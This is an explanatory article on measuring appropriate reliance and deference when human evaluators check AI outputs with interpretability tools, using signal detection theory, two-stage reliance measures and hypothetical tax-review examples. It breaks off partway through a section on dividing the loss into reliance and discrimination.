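# Measuring appropriate reliance and deference when evaluators use interpretability tools

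## Evaluators, tools and the difference between relying and deferring

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. The idea comes from research on automation and human–computer interaction, and it matters wherever an organisation places a person, called an evaluator, between a model and a decision. For example, a doctor may overrule a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer a suggested refusal. Developers increasingly give evaluators an interpretability tool, which displays how the model reached its output, hoping they will catch more of its mistakes. The tool may help evaluators tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it may just make them accept more outputs, right or wrong.

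Suppose a reviewer at an accounting firm checks 100 answers that a language model has drafted to clients' tax questions. Twenty of the answers are wrong, so the error base rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) is 20%. She approves or rejects each answer without further help. A week later she receives another 100 answers with the same base rate, but this time each comes with the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. The numbers in this example are invented.

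| Answers | Display | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right | none | 60 | 20 |
| 80 right | written reasoning | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong | none | 8 | 12 |
| 20 wrong | written reasoning | 12 | 8 |

The evaluator can accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, so each decision has one of four outcomes. Researchers usually call rejecting a right answer under-reliance and accepting a wrong one over-reliance. When the display appears, the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of right answers that she accepts, rises from 75% to 90%. The error detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that she rejects or corrects, falls from 60% to 40%.

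The scheme fits tasks with only two possible answers better, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. The tax reviewer who rejects an answer still has to find a better one. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, adds that people rarely accept or reject a language model's entire output. They adopt part of it, edit it, or borrow a theme. Liao also asks who decides whether an output is good. A cover letter written by a model may look fine to the applicant but unfair to a competing applicant. Most experiments avoid both problems by using questions with a known answer and a yes-or-no decision.

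### Kinds of interpretability tool

Feature highlights mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output, such as words in an email or pixels in a scan. For images, a common method estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that highlights show which inputs mattered but not how the model used them, and that different methods can produce very different highlights for the same prediction.

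Other models are designed with parts that users can see. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named concepts are present in the input, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used one that sorts photographs of sparrows into two species by six features, including a striped chest. If the model misses the stripes, the user can switch that concept on and see the predicted species change.

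Intermediate predictions are a system's predictions from part of the evidence. In an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), some participants saw a model's overall verdict on the asking price, along with one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications. Each verdict came from a separate query to the model, so the partial verdicts are extra evidence about the car, not a record of the steps behind the overall verdict.

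Some tools read a network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property in those numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a large set of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The logit lens translates the model's state at each layer into the words closest to it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens* that a word ranked high at one layer may be overwritten later.

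Newer tools turn activations into ordinary sentences, which are far easier for an evaluator to read but can mislead in new ways. Natural language autoencoders write descriptions of activations, and Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed extensions partly to reduce false claims in these descriptions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Because the oracle is itself trained, it can develop blind spots, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates.

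Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text a language model produces on the way to its answer. Anyone can read it without special equipment. However, it may not match the computation that produced the answer, and Barez and colleagues list this as a problem that needs its own tests.

There is little evidence from human studies on any of this. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found 128 (0.7%) with some form of human study. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a higher share, 11% of 617 papers, at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The counts cover different literatures and used different methods (Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify the papers), but neither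 suggests that testing on people is routine.

Existing studies mostly test explanations of predictive models or, more recently, written reasoning, and few test tools that read a language model's internals. According to Lincroft and colleagues, almost all evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other methods, chiefly those that score the importance of inputs. Their own experiment gave 61 non-experts either a logit-lens interface or an existing teaching tool, then tested what they had learned about language models. The result was inconclusive, and participants did not have to judge whether an output was right. The intended audience may partly explain this gap. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors. For now, researchers must infer how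 such tools affect ordinary evaluators largely by analogy with feature highlights and written explanations.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is an act that an experimenter can observe and count, because the evaluator either follows the output or does not. People often show one without the other. A reviewer who distrusts the model may still approve its answers because a deadline is close, and a reviewer who thinks highly of it may reject an answer in an area she knows well. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also shape the decision. A questionnaire showing that users trust a tool is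 therefore weak evidence of what they do with it.

Deference is a form of reliance in which the evaluator accepts outputs because the model gave them. A single decision cannot reveal it. When the tax reviewer approves a right answer, the record looks the same whether she worked through the rule herself or accepted the answer without checking. Detecting deference requires a set of decisions that includes wrong outputs. If a tool raises acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike, as in the table above, the pattern suggests deference, but it shows only that the reviewer has become more willing to accept outputs, and an experimenter still has to infer why. If acceptance of right outputs rises while acceptance of wrong ones falls, she has become better at telling them apart.

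### What counts as appropriate

The standard reference, a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation, gave examples of inappropriate reliance but, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes, did not define appropriate reliance. The definition now in common use, from Schemmer and colleagues, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Liao's shorter version is that people should adopt outputs "when and only when" they are good. This definition needs both the correct acceptance rate, which corresponds to "when", and the error detection rate, which corresponds to "only when".

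Researchers do not always measure both when they report "appropriate reliance". Mishra and colleagues score it as the share of final decisions that are correct, which is the same as team accuracy. In one formula, Liao defines it as the probability of agreeing with the model when the model is right, and treats over-reliance as a separate quantity. The tax reviewer's "appropriate reliance" improves with the display on either measure (from 72% to 80% on the first and from 75% to 90% on the second), although she catches fewer errors.

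In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined how widespread such differences are. From 729 search results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and grouped them by their view of appropriate reliance. Ten papers use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the model's output with the final decision. Ten use the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which also takes into account the evaluator's initial judgement. Two use the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. The table gives each view's labels for the eight possible sequences.

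| Evaluator's first answer | Model's output | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | no label | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
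| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | no label | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial reliance |

The traditional labels depend only on the model's output and the final answer, so they can be applied to almost any experiment. However, they cannot distinguish an evaluator who gave up a right answer because of the model from one who shared the model's mistake from the start. The appropriateness view can, but it leaves out the four sequences in which evaluator and model start out both right or both wrong. An evaluator with the same blind spots as the model can miss many errors in those sequences. The dominance view labels all eight sequences,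 though some of its labels are odd ("beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for a right one). It is also the closest to the concept of deference, because it addresses the worry that people will become subservient to the machine and substitute its judgement for their own.

Of the 22 papers in the review, 16 report decision accuracy, the most common measure, while 13 report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. Twenty used novices as participants, many of them crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system, so the review mostly shows how laypeople behave in artificial tasks. Among the interventions it covers, feature-based and example-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance, while designs that forced people to think before accepting advice improved it.

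### One-stage and two-stage designs

Which of these labels a researcher can use depends on when participants see the model's output. In a one-stage design, they see it from the start. In the used-car experiment, for example, 240 people each judged whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or overpriced, with the model's advice already on the screen. In a two-stage design, participants first give their own answer, then see the output and may revise their answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) draws on a two-stage dataset. In it, 437 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses unaided, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI prediction, some with feature highlights and some without.

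Most studies use a two-stage design. Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, twenty used one and four used a one-stage design (some used both). Because the evaluator in a two-stage design answers before and after seeing the advice, the experimenter can see whether the advice changed anybody's mind, and can compute measures such as the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the evaluator moves to the model's answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the one-stage design because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI system comes in, and because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. An evaluator who resists the model's errors in a two-stage laboratory task might well accept them at work if nobody asks for an opinion first.

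A one-stage study has to get its baseline elsewhere, usually from other participants. Bogani and colleagues divided people into four groups: no AI support, the model's label only, the label with its concepts, and the label with concepts that users could change. Comparison with the unaided group shows what the model contributes. Comparing the groups that saw concepts with the group that saw only the label isolates the effect of the display. The tax reviewer's two batches follow the same logic, since she saw the model's answers in both but the written reasoning only in the second.

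With the display, her correct decisions rose from 72 in 100 to 80, the same score she would have got by approving every answer unread. But 12 wrong answers now reach clients, up from 8, and the firm had assigned her to stop them. A manager who looked only at her accuracy would keep the tool. How can a tool raise average accuracy and still make oversight worse, and which measures would reveal it?

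## How average accuracy can rise while fewer errors are caught

Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, combines the correct acceptance rate with the error detection rate, but it rarely gives them equal weight. Let p be the model's accuracy, so that the error base rate is 1 − p. Let a stand for the correct acceptance rate and d for the error detection rate. Right outputs make up a share p of the total, and the evaluator decides correctly on a share a of them by accepting. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and she decides correctly on a share d of them by rejecting. Adding the two gives:

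team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × d

The tax reviewer's model was right 80% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 72% without the display (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60) and 80% with it (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40). In tasks with more than two possible answers, the formula measures only the accuracy of the decision to accept or reject.

Suppose a tool raises a and lowers d. Accuracy goes up whenever

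p × (gain in a) > (1 − p) × (loss in d)

Each percentage point of a therefore affects accuracy as much as p / (1 − p) points of d. When the model is right 80% of the time, a one-point gain in a offsets a four-point loss in d. The tax reviewer's 15-point gain in correct acceptance would offset a 60-point loss in error detection. Her detection rate was 60% to begin with, so she could have stopped catching errors altogether and her accuracy would still have been 72%.

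The exchange rate rises to nine to one when the model is right 90% of the time, and to 99 to one at 99%. If two evaluators treat right outputs alike, but one catches every error and the other catches none, their accuracy differs by only one percentage point when the model is right 99% of the time. Few experiments are large enough to detect that difference. So accuracy becomes a poorer measure of error-catching as models improve. The "appropriate reliance" score in the used-car experiment has the same weakness.

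In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found this kind of trade-off in real data, although they compared decision procedures, not displays. In the usual procedure, a person receives advice from an AI system and then decides. In their alternative, a person and the AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated the alternative by recombining answers from ten existing datasets. These contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

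The alternative was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than the usual procedure. It was 10.4 points more accurate on cases where the AI system was right, but 11.9 points less accurate where the system was wrong. The system was right 77% of the time, so the cases where accuracy rose were more than three times as common as those where it fell. Ordinary AI advice had a similar effect compared with people working alone. Subtracting the published differences shows that advice made people between five and six points more accurate where the system was right, and less accurate by about the same amount where it was wrong.

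### Two tools and a thousand answers

Suppose the accounting firm moves to a model that is right 90% of the time. The reviewer checks 1,000 answers with no display, then 1,000 with interpretability tool A, then 1,000 with tool B. The numbers are again hypothetical. The last row of the table shows what would happen if she approved every answer without reading it.

| Condition | a | d | Right accepted | Right rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Accuracy |
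|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.80 | 0.60 | 720 | 180 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| Tool A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 855 | 45 | 70 | 30 | 88.5% |
| Tool B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 855 | 45 | 85 | 15 | 87% |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

Judged by accuracy, both tools look like large improvements. However, the number of wrong answers that reach clients rises from 40 to 70 with tool A and to 85 with tool B. Clients see only the answers she accepts, and the share of those that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 7.6% with tool A and to 9.0% with tool B.

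The last row is the always-accept baseline, whose accuracy is p. The unaided reviewer falls 12 points short of it because she rejects 180 right answers while catching 60 wrong ones. An evaluator beats the baseline only if more than half of her rejections are correct, and only a quarter of this reviewer's are. As long as she is below the baseline, almost anything that makes her accept more answers will raise her accuracy, including a display with no useful information. The rise from 78% to 88.5% is therefore not evidence that tool A helped her judge the answers.

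She could get Tool B's figures without any tool by judging a quarter of the answers as carefully as before and approving the rest unread. She would accept all the correct answers in the unread part and 80% of those in the quarter she judged, or 95% overall. She would catch 60% of the errors in the quarter she judged and none in the rest, or 15% overall. A manager who saw only the accuracy figure would credit the tool with a nine-point improvement.

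### Separating judgement from readiness to accept

An evaluator may catch fewer errors because she has become more willing to accept outputs or worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions based on noisy evidence, has a separate measure for each of these changes.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a memory test to explain why two measures are needed. Participants study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones, and call each face "old" or "new". One participant correctly classifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. Another correctly classifies 98% of the old faces but only half of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Despite the difference in average accuracy, the two score about the same on the theory's measure of memory, because the second participant just says "old" more readily.

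The theory also applies to checking AI outputs. The evaluator forms an overall impression of how sound each output is. Right outputs look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers are persuasive and some right ones look odd. She accepts every output that looks sounder than her acceptance threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the difference in average apparent soundness between right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations. (It is different from d, the error detection rate.) If d-prime is zero, right and wrong outputs look the same to her.

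Neither quantity is directly observable, but both follow from the two acceptance rates:

d-prime = z(a) − z(1 − d)

threshold = −½ × [z(a) + z(1 − d)]

Here 1 − d is the share of wrong outputs she accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A threshold of zero means she is as likely to accept a wrong output as to reject a right one, and a negative threshold means she leans towards accepting. Berger and colleagues use the same formulas to study how people respond to AI advice.

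Without a tool, the reviewer's sensitivity is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. With tool A, her sensitivity is z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.645 − 0.524, or 1.12. With tool B, it is z(0.95) − z(0.85) = 1.645 − 1.036, or 0.61. Her threshold moves from −0.29 without a tool to −1.08 with tool A and −1.34 with tool B.

So tool A makes her more lenient but barely changes her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If she had relaxed her standards without the tool until she accepted 95% of the right answers, she would have caught about 29 of the 100 errors, compared with 30 with the tool. The display in the earlier example, with 100 answers in each batch, also mainly changed her threshold for accepting answers, since her sensitivity was 0.93 without the display and 1.03 with it.

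Both tools make the reviewer a worse safeguard, because more errors get past her, but only tool B makes her worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can move a person's threshold, so the firm might undo the harm from tool A by telling her to be stricter. With tool B, stricter instructions would not be enough unless they also restored her ability to spot errors. They might do so if she has stopped reading most of the answers, because d-prime is calculated over the whole batch, and good judgement on only a few answers can produce the same value as poor judgement on all of them.

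*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. A tool can raise their sensitivity only if it helps them notice evidence of an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists obstacles to this, such as poorly designed interfaces, too little time and a lack of training. The evidence that explanations overcome these obstacles is weak. Berger and colleagues calculated sensitivity and threshold for 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no clear overall pattern in either.

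### What the sensitivity measure assumes

These formulas assume that the evaluator's impressions follow a bell curve for both right and wrong outputs, and that the two curves have the same spread. The second assumption, called equal variance, may well fail for AI outputs. For example, wrong answers could vary more than right ones if some are absurd and others contain a single slip in an otherwise perfect argument.

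The verdict on tool A depends on this assumption about spread. If impressions of wrong answers had one and a half times the spread of impressions of right ones, the same acceptance rates would mean that the distance between the averages had shrunk from 1.22 to 0.86 standard deviations (using the spread for right answers as the unit). Tool A would then have damaged her judgement as well. Researchers cannot tell which assumption is correct from a single pair of acceptance rates, but they can check by asking evaluators how confident they are in each decision, which shows how the two rates move together as the threshold changes.

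Reporting accuracy instead of using the theory does not avoid the problem, because, as Wixted points out, percent correct also implies a theory of how people decide, although its users seldom state it. Reporting the rates separately at least lets readers see the pattern before anyone applies a model to it.

It is also hard to tell why an evaluator is catching fewer errors if that evaluator almost never rejects right outputs. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes this problem in vigilance research, where people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them over time. A loss of sensitivity would lower detection and raise false alarms, while a more cautious threshold for reporting targets would lower both. If false alarms start close to zero, they cannot fall much further, so the two explanations look alike.

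Suppose an evaluator of AI outputs already accepts 99.9% of correct outputs, so she raises almost no false alarms. If a new tool halves the number of errors she catches, the experimenter will struggle to tell whether she has become more lenient or less able to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, because her acceptance rate for correct outputs has almost no room to rise. In either case, she lets more errors through and her error detection rate falls.

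### When the trade is worth making

Whether tool A does harm depends on what the mistakes cost. It spares the firm 135 false rejections, since the number of right answers she rejects falls from 180 to 45. It also lets through 30 more wrong answers. Dividing 135 by 30 gives 4.5, so the tool does net harm once a missed error costs more than 4.5 times as much as a false rejection. For instance, if a false rejection wastes one hour of staff time, tool A loses the firm money as soon as a wrong answer sent to a client takes more than four and a half hours to put right. The general break-even ratio is

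p × (gain in a) / [(1 − p) × (loss in d)]

Accuracy gives the two mistakes equal weight, which sets the ratio at one. Few people would defend that ratio in tax advice, medicine or security screening.

The comparison should also include the always-accept baseline. Compared with tool A, approving everything would avoid 45 false rejections but let through 30 more errors, a ratio of 1.5. If a missed error is less than 1.5 times as harmful as a false rejection, the firm does best to approve everything. Between 1.5 and 4.5, tool A is the best of the four options in the table, and above 4.5 the firm should take the tool away. Tool B is never better than tool A, because the reviewer accepts as many right answers with it but catches fewer wrong ones.

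The tool's effect on the reviewer's accuracy also depends on p, the share of the model's outputs that are right. If her two rates stay the same, tool A changes her accuracy by p × 0.15 − (1 − p) × 0.30, which is negative when p is below two thirds. On hard questions where the model is right only 60% of the time, she would score 72% without the tool and 69% with it. An experimenter who tests the tool on questions the model mostly gets right will therefore report a benefit, while one who includes many more wrong outputs may report harm, even though people behaved identically in both studies.

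The two rates may change in practice, because evaluators may become more suspicious when they notice a run of bad answers. But a deployed model can get worse without anybody noticing, for instance when clients start to ask about a new tax rule. A tool that makes evaluators more lenient leaves the firm more exposed to such a decline.

### How much people adhere, and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues built a framework for one-stage studies. They first measure adherence, the share of recommendations a person follows, right or wrong. Then they assess how well the person chose which ones to follow. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person correctly follows the recommendation plus the share in which she correctly overrides it.

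Each level of adherence allows only a certain range of accuracy. Suppose a model makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. She scores 100% if she follows the seven right ones and 40% if she follows all three wrong ones and four right ones. If she cannot tell right from wrong recommendations and picks seven at random, her expected score is 58%. As long as the model does better than chance, that expected score rises linearly with adherence, reaching the model's own accuracy when she follows every recommendation. A tool can therefore raise accuracy just by increasing adherence, even among people who cannot spot errors.

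Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical interventions. At the start, people follow half the recommendations of a model that is right 70% of the time, and their accuracy is 50% because they cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The first intervention lowers adherence to 30%, and people override every wrong recommendation along with many right ones. The second raises adherence to 90%, and people follow every wrong recommendation and override only right ones. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%, so two tools can produce the same accuracy with error detection rates of 100% and zero.

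The framework also shows when a person can improve on the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations must score below 90%, however well they choose which ones to reject. The unaided tax reviewer accepts 76%, so she could score at most 86% even with perfect choices. Schoeffer and colleagues call adherence below the model's accuracy under-reliance and adherence above it over-reliance. By this definition, the reviewer under-relies without a tool and over-relies with either tool. These labels describe a whole set of decisions, while the more common ones apply to each decision separately.

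Schoeffer and colleagues use a measure called Q to score how well people choose. It runs from 0, the lowest accuracy possible at a given level of adherence, to 1, the highest. The reviewer's Q is 0.60 without a tool, 0.40 with tool A and 0.25 with tool B. By this measure tool A looks harmful to judgement, although d-prime hardly moved. The two measures disagree because the meaning of Q depends on adherence. Q equals the error detection rate over most of the range in which adherence is below the model's accuracy, and the share of overrides that are correct when adherence is above it. The reviewer's adherence is on one side of the model's accuracy without a tool and on the other with either tool, so her unaided score measures something different from the other two.

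This also makes Q harder to compare across studies than Schoeffer and colleagues suggest by describing it as independent of the model's accuracy. When adherence is high, a person who overrides at random will have a Q of 1 − p, which is 0.43 for a model that is right 57% of the time and 0.33 for one that is right 67% of the time.

Breaking results into the four outcomes is more useful, and Schoeffer and colleagues did so for earlier experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed 85.9% of a model's predictions with static explanations and 87.9% with interactive ones, although the model was right only about 67% of the time. The error detection rates, calculated from the published breakdown, were roughly 13% and 8%. Accuracy was 61.5% and 60.7%, so a reader who saw only those figures would think the two kinds of explanation were almost equivalent and would not know how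 few errors people caught with either.

A person who cannot tell the model's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones can still beat its accuracy by luck, so doing so does not prove good judgement either. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that when 60 of 100 recommendations are correct, such a person who follows 95 of the 100 has a 31% chance of outscoring the model.

For cases where one mistake is worse than the other, they suggest replacing accuracy with an F-score, which combines precision (here, the share of accepted outputs that are right) with recall (the share of right outputs that the person accepts). F0.5 gives more weight to precision, so it penalises missed errors more heavily. The unaided reviewer still scores lowest, with an F0.5 of 0.914, against 0.917 with tool B, 0.918 for accepting everything and 0.929 with tool A. When 90% of outputs are right, even accepting everything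 gives a precision of 90%, so missed errors can lower the score only a little. An explicit cost for each kind of mistake is easier to interpret, and it requires the firm to state how costly it thinks a missed error is.

### Should an evaluator defer to a better model?

Some researchers would argue that catching fewer errors need not be a defect, because people interfere too much. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that once an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, their attempts to correct it usually make the results worse. It cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI system about 80%. The article suggests that people override such systems partly because they want to contribute, even where approving every recommendation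 might be "the statistically optimal approach".

Another In-Mind article, *Human oversight of AI*, uses the example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctor and system make mistakes independently, only the doctor is right in 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.1) and only the system is right in 18% (0.9 × 0.2). They disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in about 69% of those. A doctor who can't tell which disagreements she is right about should therefore defer to the system every time. If she keeps to her own diagnosis every time, accuracy drops from 90% to 80%.

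In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Working alone, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI system was right 87% of the time. Following its advice more often would have made them considerably more accurate without their getting any better at judging it.

Deferring to an output that proves wrong can also be reasonable if everything the evaluator could see suggested that it was 95% likely to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the standard definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on how each case turned out.

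One proposed method compares people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. At a minimum, the human and model together should do better than either always following the model or always following the human. The method then divides any shortfall from the rational benchmark into reliance loss and discrimination loss, and this division requires the evaluator's own answer.

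In this framework, an explanation cannot improve the decisions of a perfectly rational decision-maker, who already uses all the information in the case and the recommendation. Real evaluators don't use all of it, so an interpretability tool can help them, but only by showing them something they would otherwise have missed.

Suppose the tax reviewer tries to maximize her accuracy. Her sensitivity is 1.10, and the model is right 90% of the time. Under the equal-variance assumption, her best threshold is so lenient that she would catch only about seven of the 100 errors, and her accuracy would be 90.2%. The odds are nine to one that any given answer is right, and at her level of skill, she rarely has strong enough evidence of an error to outweigh them. Her threshold with tool A is still less lenient than the one that would maximize her accuracy.

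Accuracy is the wrong goal for someone whose job is to catch errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and In-Mind's article on oversight describes the overseers' task as detecting errors, discriminatory results and other dangerous outputs. If a model is 90% accurate, a firm gets that accuracy whether or not it employs a reviewer. The reviewer contributes by stopping errors, and under the most accurate policy she would stop almost none.

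A missed error may also be much worse than a false rejection. If it is nine times as bad, the reviewer's best threshold becomes neutral, and she should catch about 71 of the 100 errors instead of seven, even though her skill and the model haven't changed.

However, at that strict threshold she also rejects about 263 of the 900 right answers. Only higher sensitivity would reduce both kinds of mistake at once, and it is far from certain that overseers can achieve it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations bring in AI systems to improve on human experts and then appoint those same experts to check them. According to In-Mind's article on oversight, there is limited evidence that people succeed in this role, although there are some promising examples.

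Deference therefore makes sense when the model is reliably better than the evaluator, she cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones, and a missed error does little more harm than a false rejection. In that case, the firm has little reason to pay for the review. If it keeps a reviewer who approves nearly everything, its clients may trust the answers more because a person approved them, even though her review made them almost no safer.

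## Measures that need the evaluator's own answer first

A two-stage design records the evaluator's own answer before she sees the model's. Researchers can then tell whether she gave up a right answer because of the model or had already made the same mistake herself, which they cannot tell from the error detection rate.

Suppose the tax reviewer gets 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a client may deduct an expense. She answers each one herself, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. She never changes her answer when the model agrees with it. Later she answers another 100 questions the same way, but also sees the model's written reasoning along with its answer. The numbers are invented.

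| Her first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Finally right, no display | Finally right, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| wrong | right | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| right | wrong | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 84 |

The reviewer is right 63% of the time when she works alone, and the model is right 85% of the time. Her accuracy rises to 79% when she sees the model's answer, and to 84% when she also sees the written reasoning.

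### Agreement, switching and their two parts

The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the model's, rises from 82% to 93% with the display. Much of this agreement does not reflect reliance, because the reviewer gave the same answer as the model in 62 cases before she saw any advice.

The switching rate counts only the 38 cases in which the evaluator initially disagreed with the model. She switches to the model's answer in 20 of them without the display (18 rightly, two wrongly) and in 31 with it (26 rightly, five wrongly), so her switching rate rises from 53% to 82%. Raees and Papangelis found this measure and the previous one in eight of their 22 papers each, and they object that neither takes account of whether the model was right.

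Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers where the model is right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / right first answers where the model is wrong

| Measure | No display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 84% |
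| Agreement rate | 82% | 93% |
| Switching rate | 53% | 82% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 20% |

With the display, the reviewer accepts more of the model's corrections, but she also gives up five of her eight right answers instead of two. Accuracy still rises because the model can correct her in 30 cases and mislead her in only eight. A one-point change in RAIR therefore affects accuracy as much as a 3.75-point change in RSR. A researcher who reported only accuracy, switching and RAIR would miss the harm done by the display.

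RSR means little without RAIR, because an evaluator who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0. One who always follows the model has the reverse. In a yes-or-no task, someone who switches at random adopts the model's right and wrong answers at the same rate, so her RAIR and RSR add up to 1. A higher sum means she switches more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. The reviewer's sum falls from 1.35 to 1.24. Most of the drop in her RSR comes from switching more readily, since her sensitivity (d-prime) on the 38 disagreements falls only from 0.93 to 0.79.

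The two measures also show whether she improves on the model's accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues point out that she does so only if she saves more cases by keeping her right answers than she loses by refusing good advice. With the display, she saves three and loses four, which leaves her one point below the model's 85%.

### An experiment with highlighted words

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their answer. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the prediction, highlighted by a common method called LIME. The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

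| | Prediction only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The rise in RAIR was just significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlights reduced under-reliance and that people were not simply following the model more often, which would also have lowered RSR.

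The data do not support a conclusion this strong. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five, so RSR could have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

The group without highlights switched to the model's answer in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28% of those where it would have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues also take this group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the group was almost as reluctant to switch when the model was right. With highlights, the two switching rates were 39% and 31%, so the highlights may have helped a little. Most people can barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews, so the participants had little knowledge to test the highlights against.

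### Dividing the loss into reliance and discrimination

RAIR and RSR measure what happened to right and wrong first answers. Guo and colleagues instead measure how much accuracy, or any other payoff, an evaluator loses by following the model too often or too rarely, and how much she loses by following it in the wrong cases. The tax example can illustrate the steps of their method if each right answer scores one point.

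The **reliance level** is the probability that the evaluator chooses the model's answer when it differs from her own. In a yes-or-no task this is the switching rate, so the reviewer's level is 53% without the display and 82% with it.

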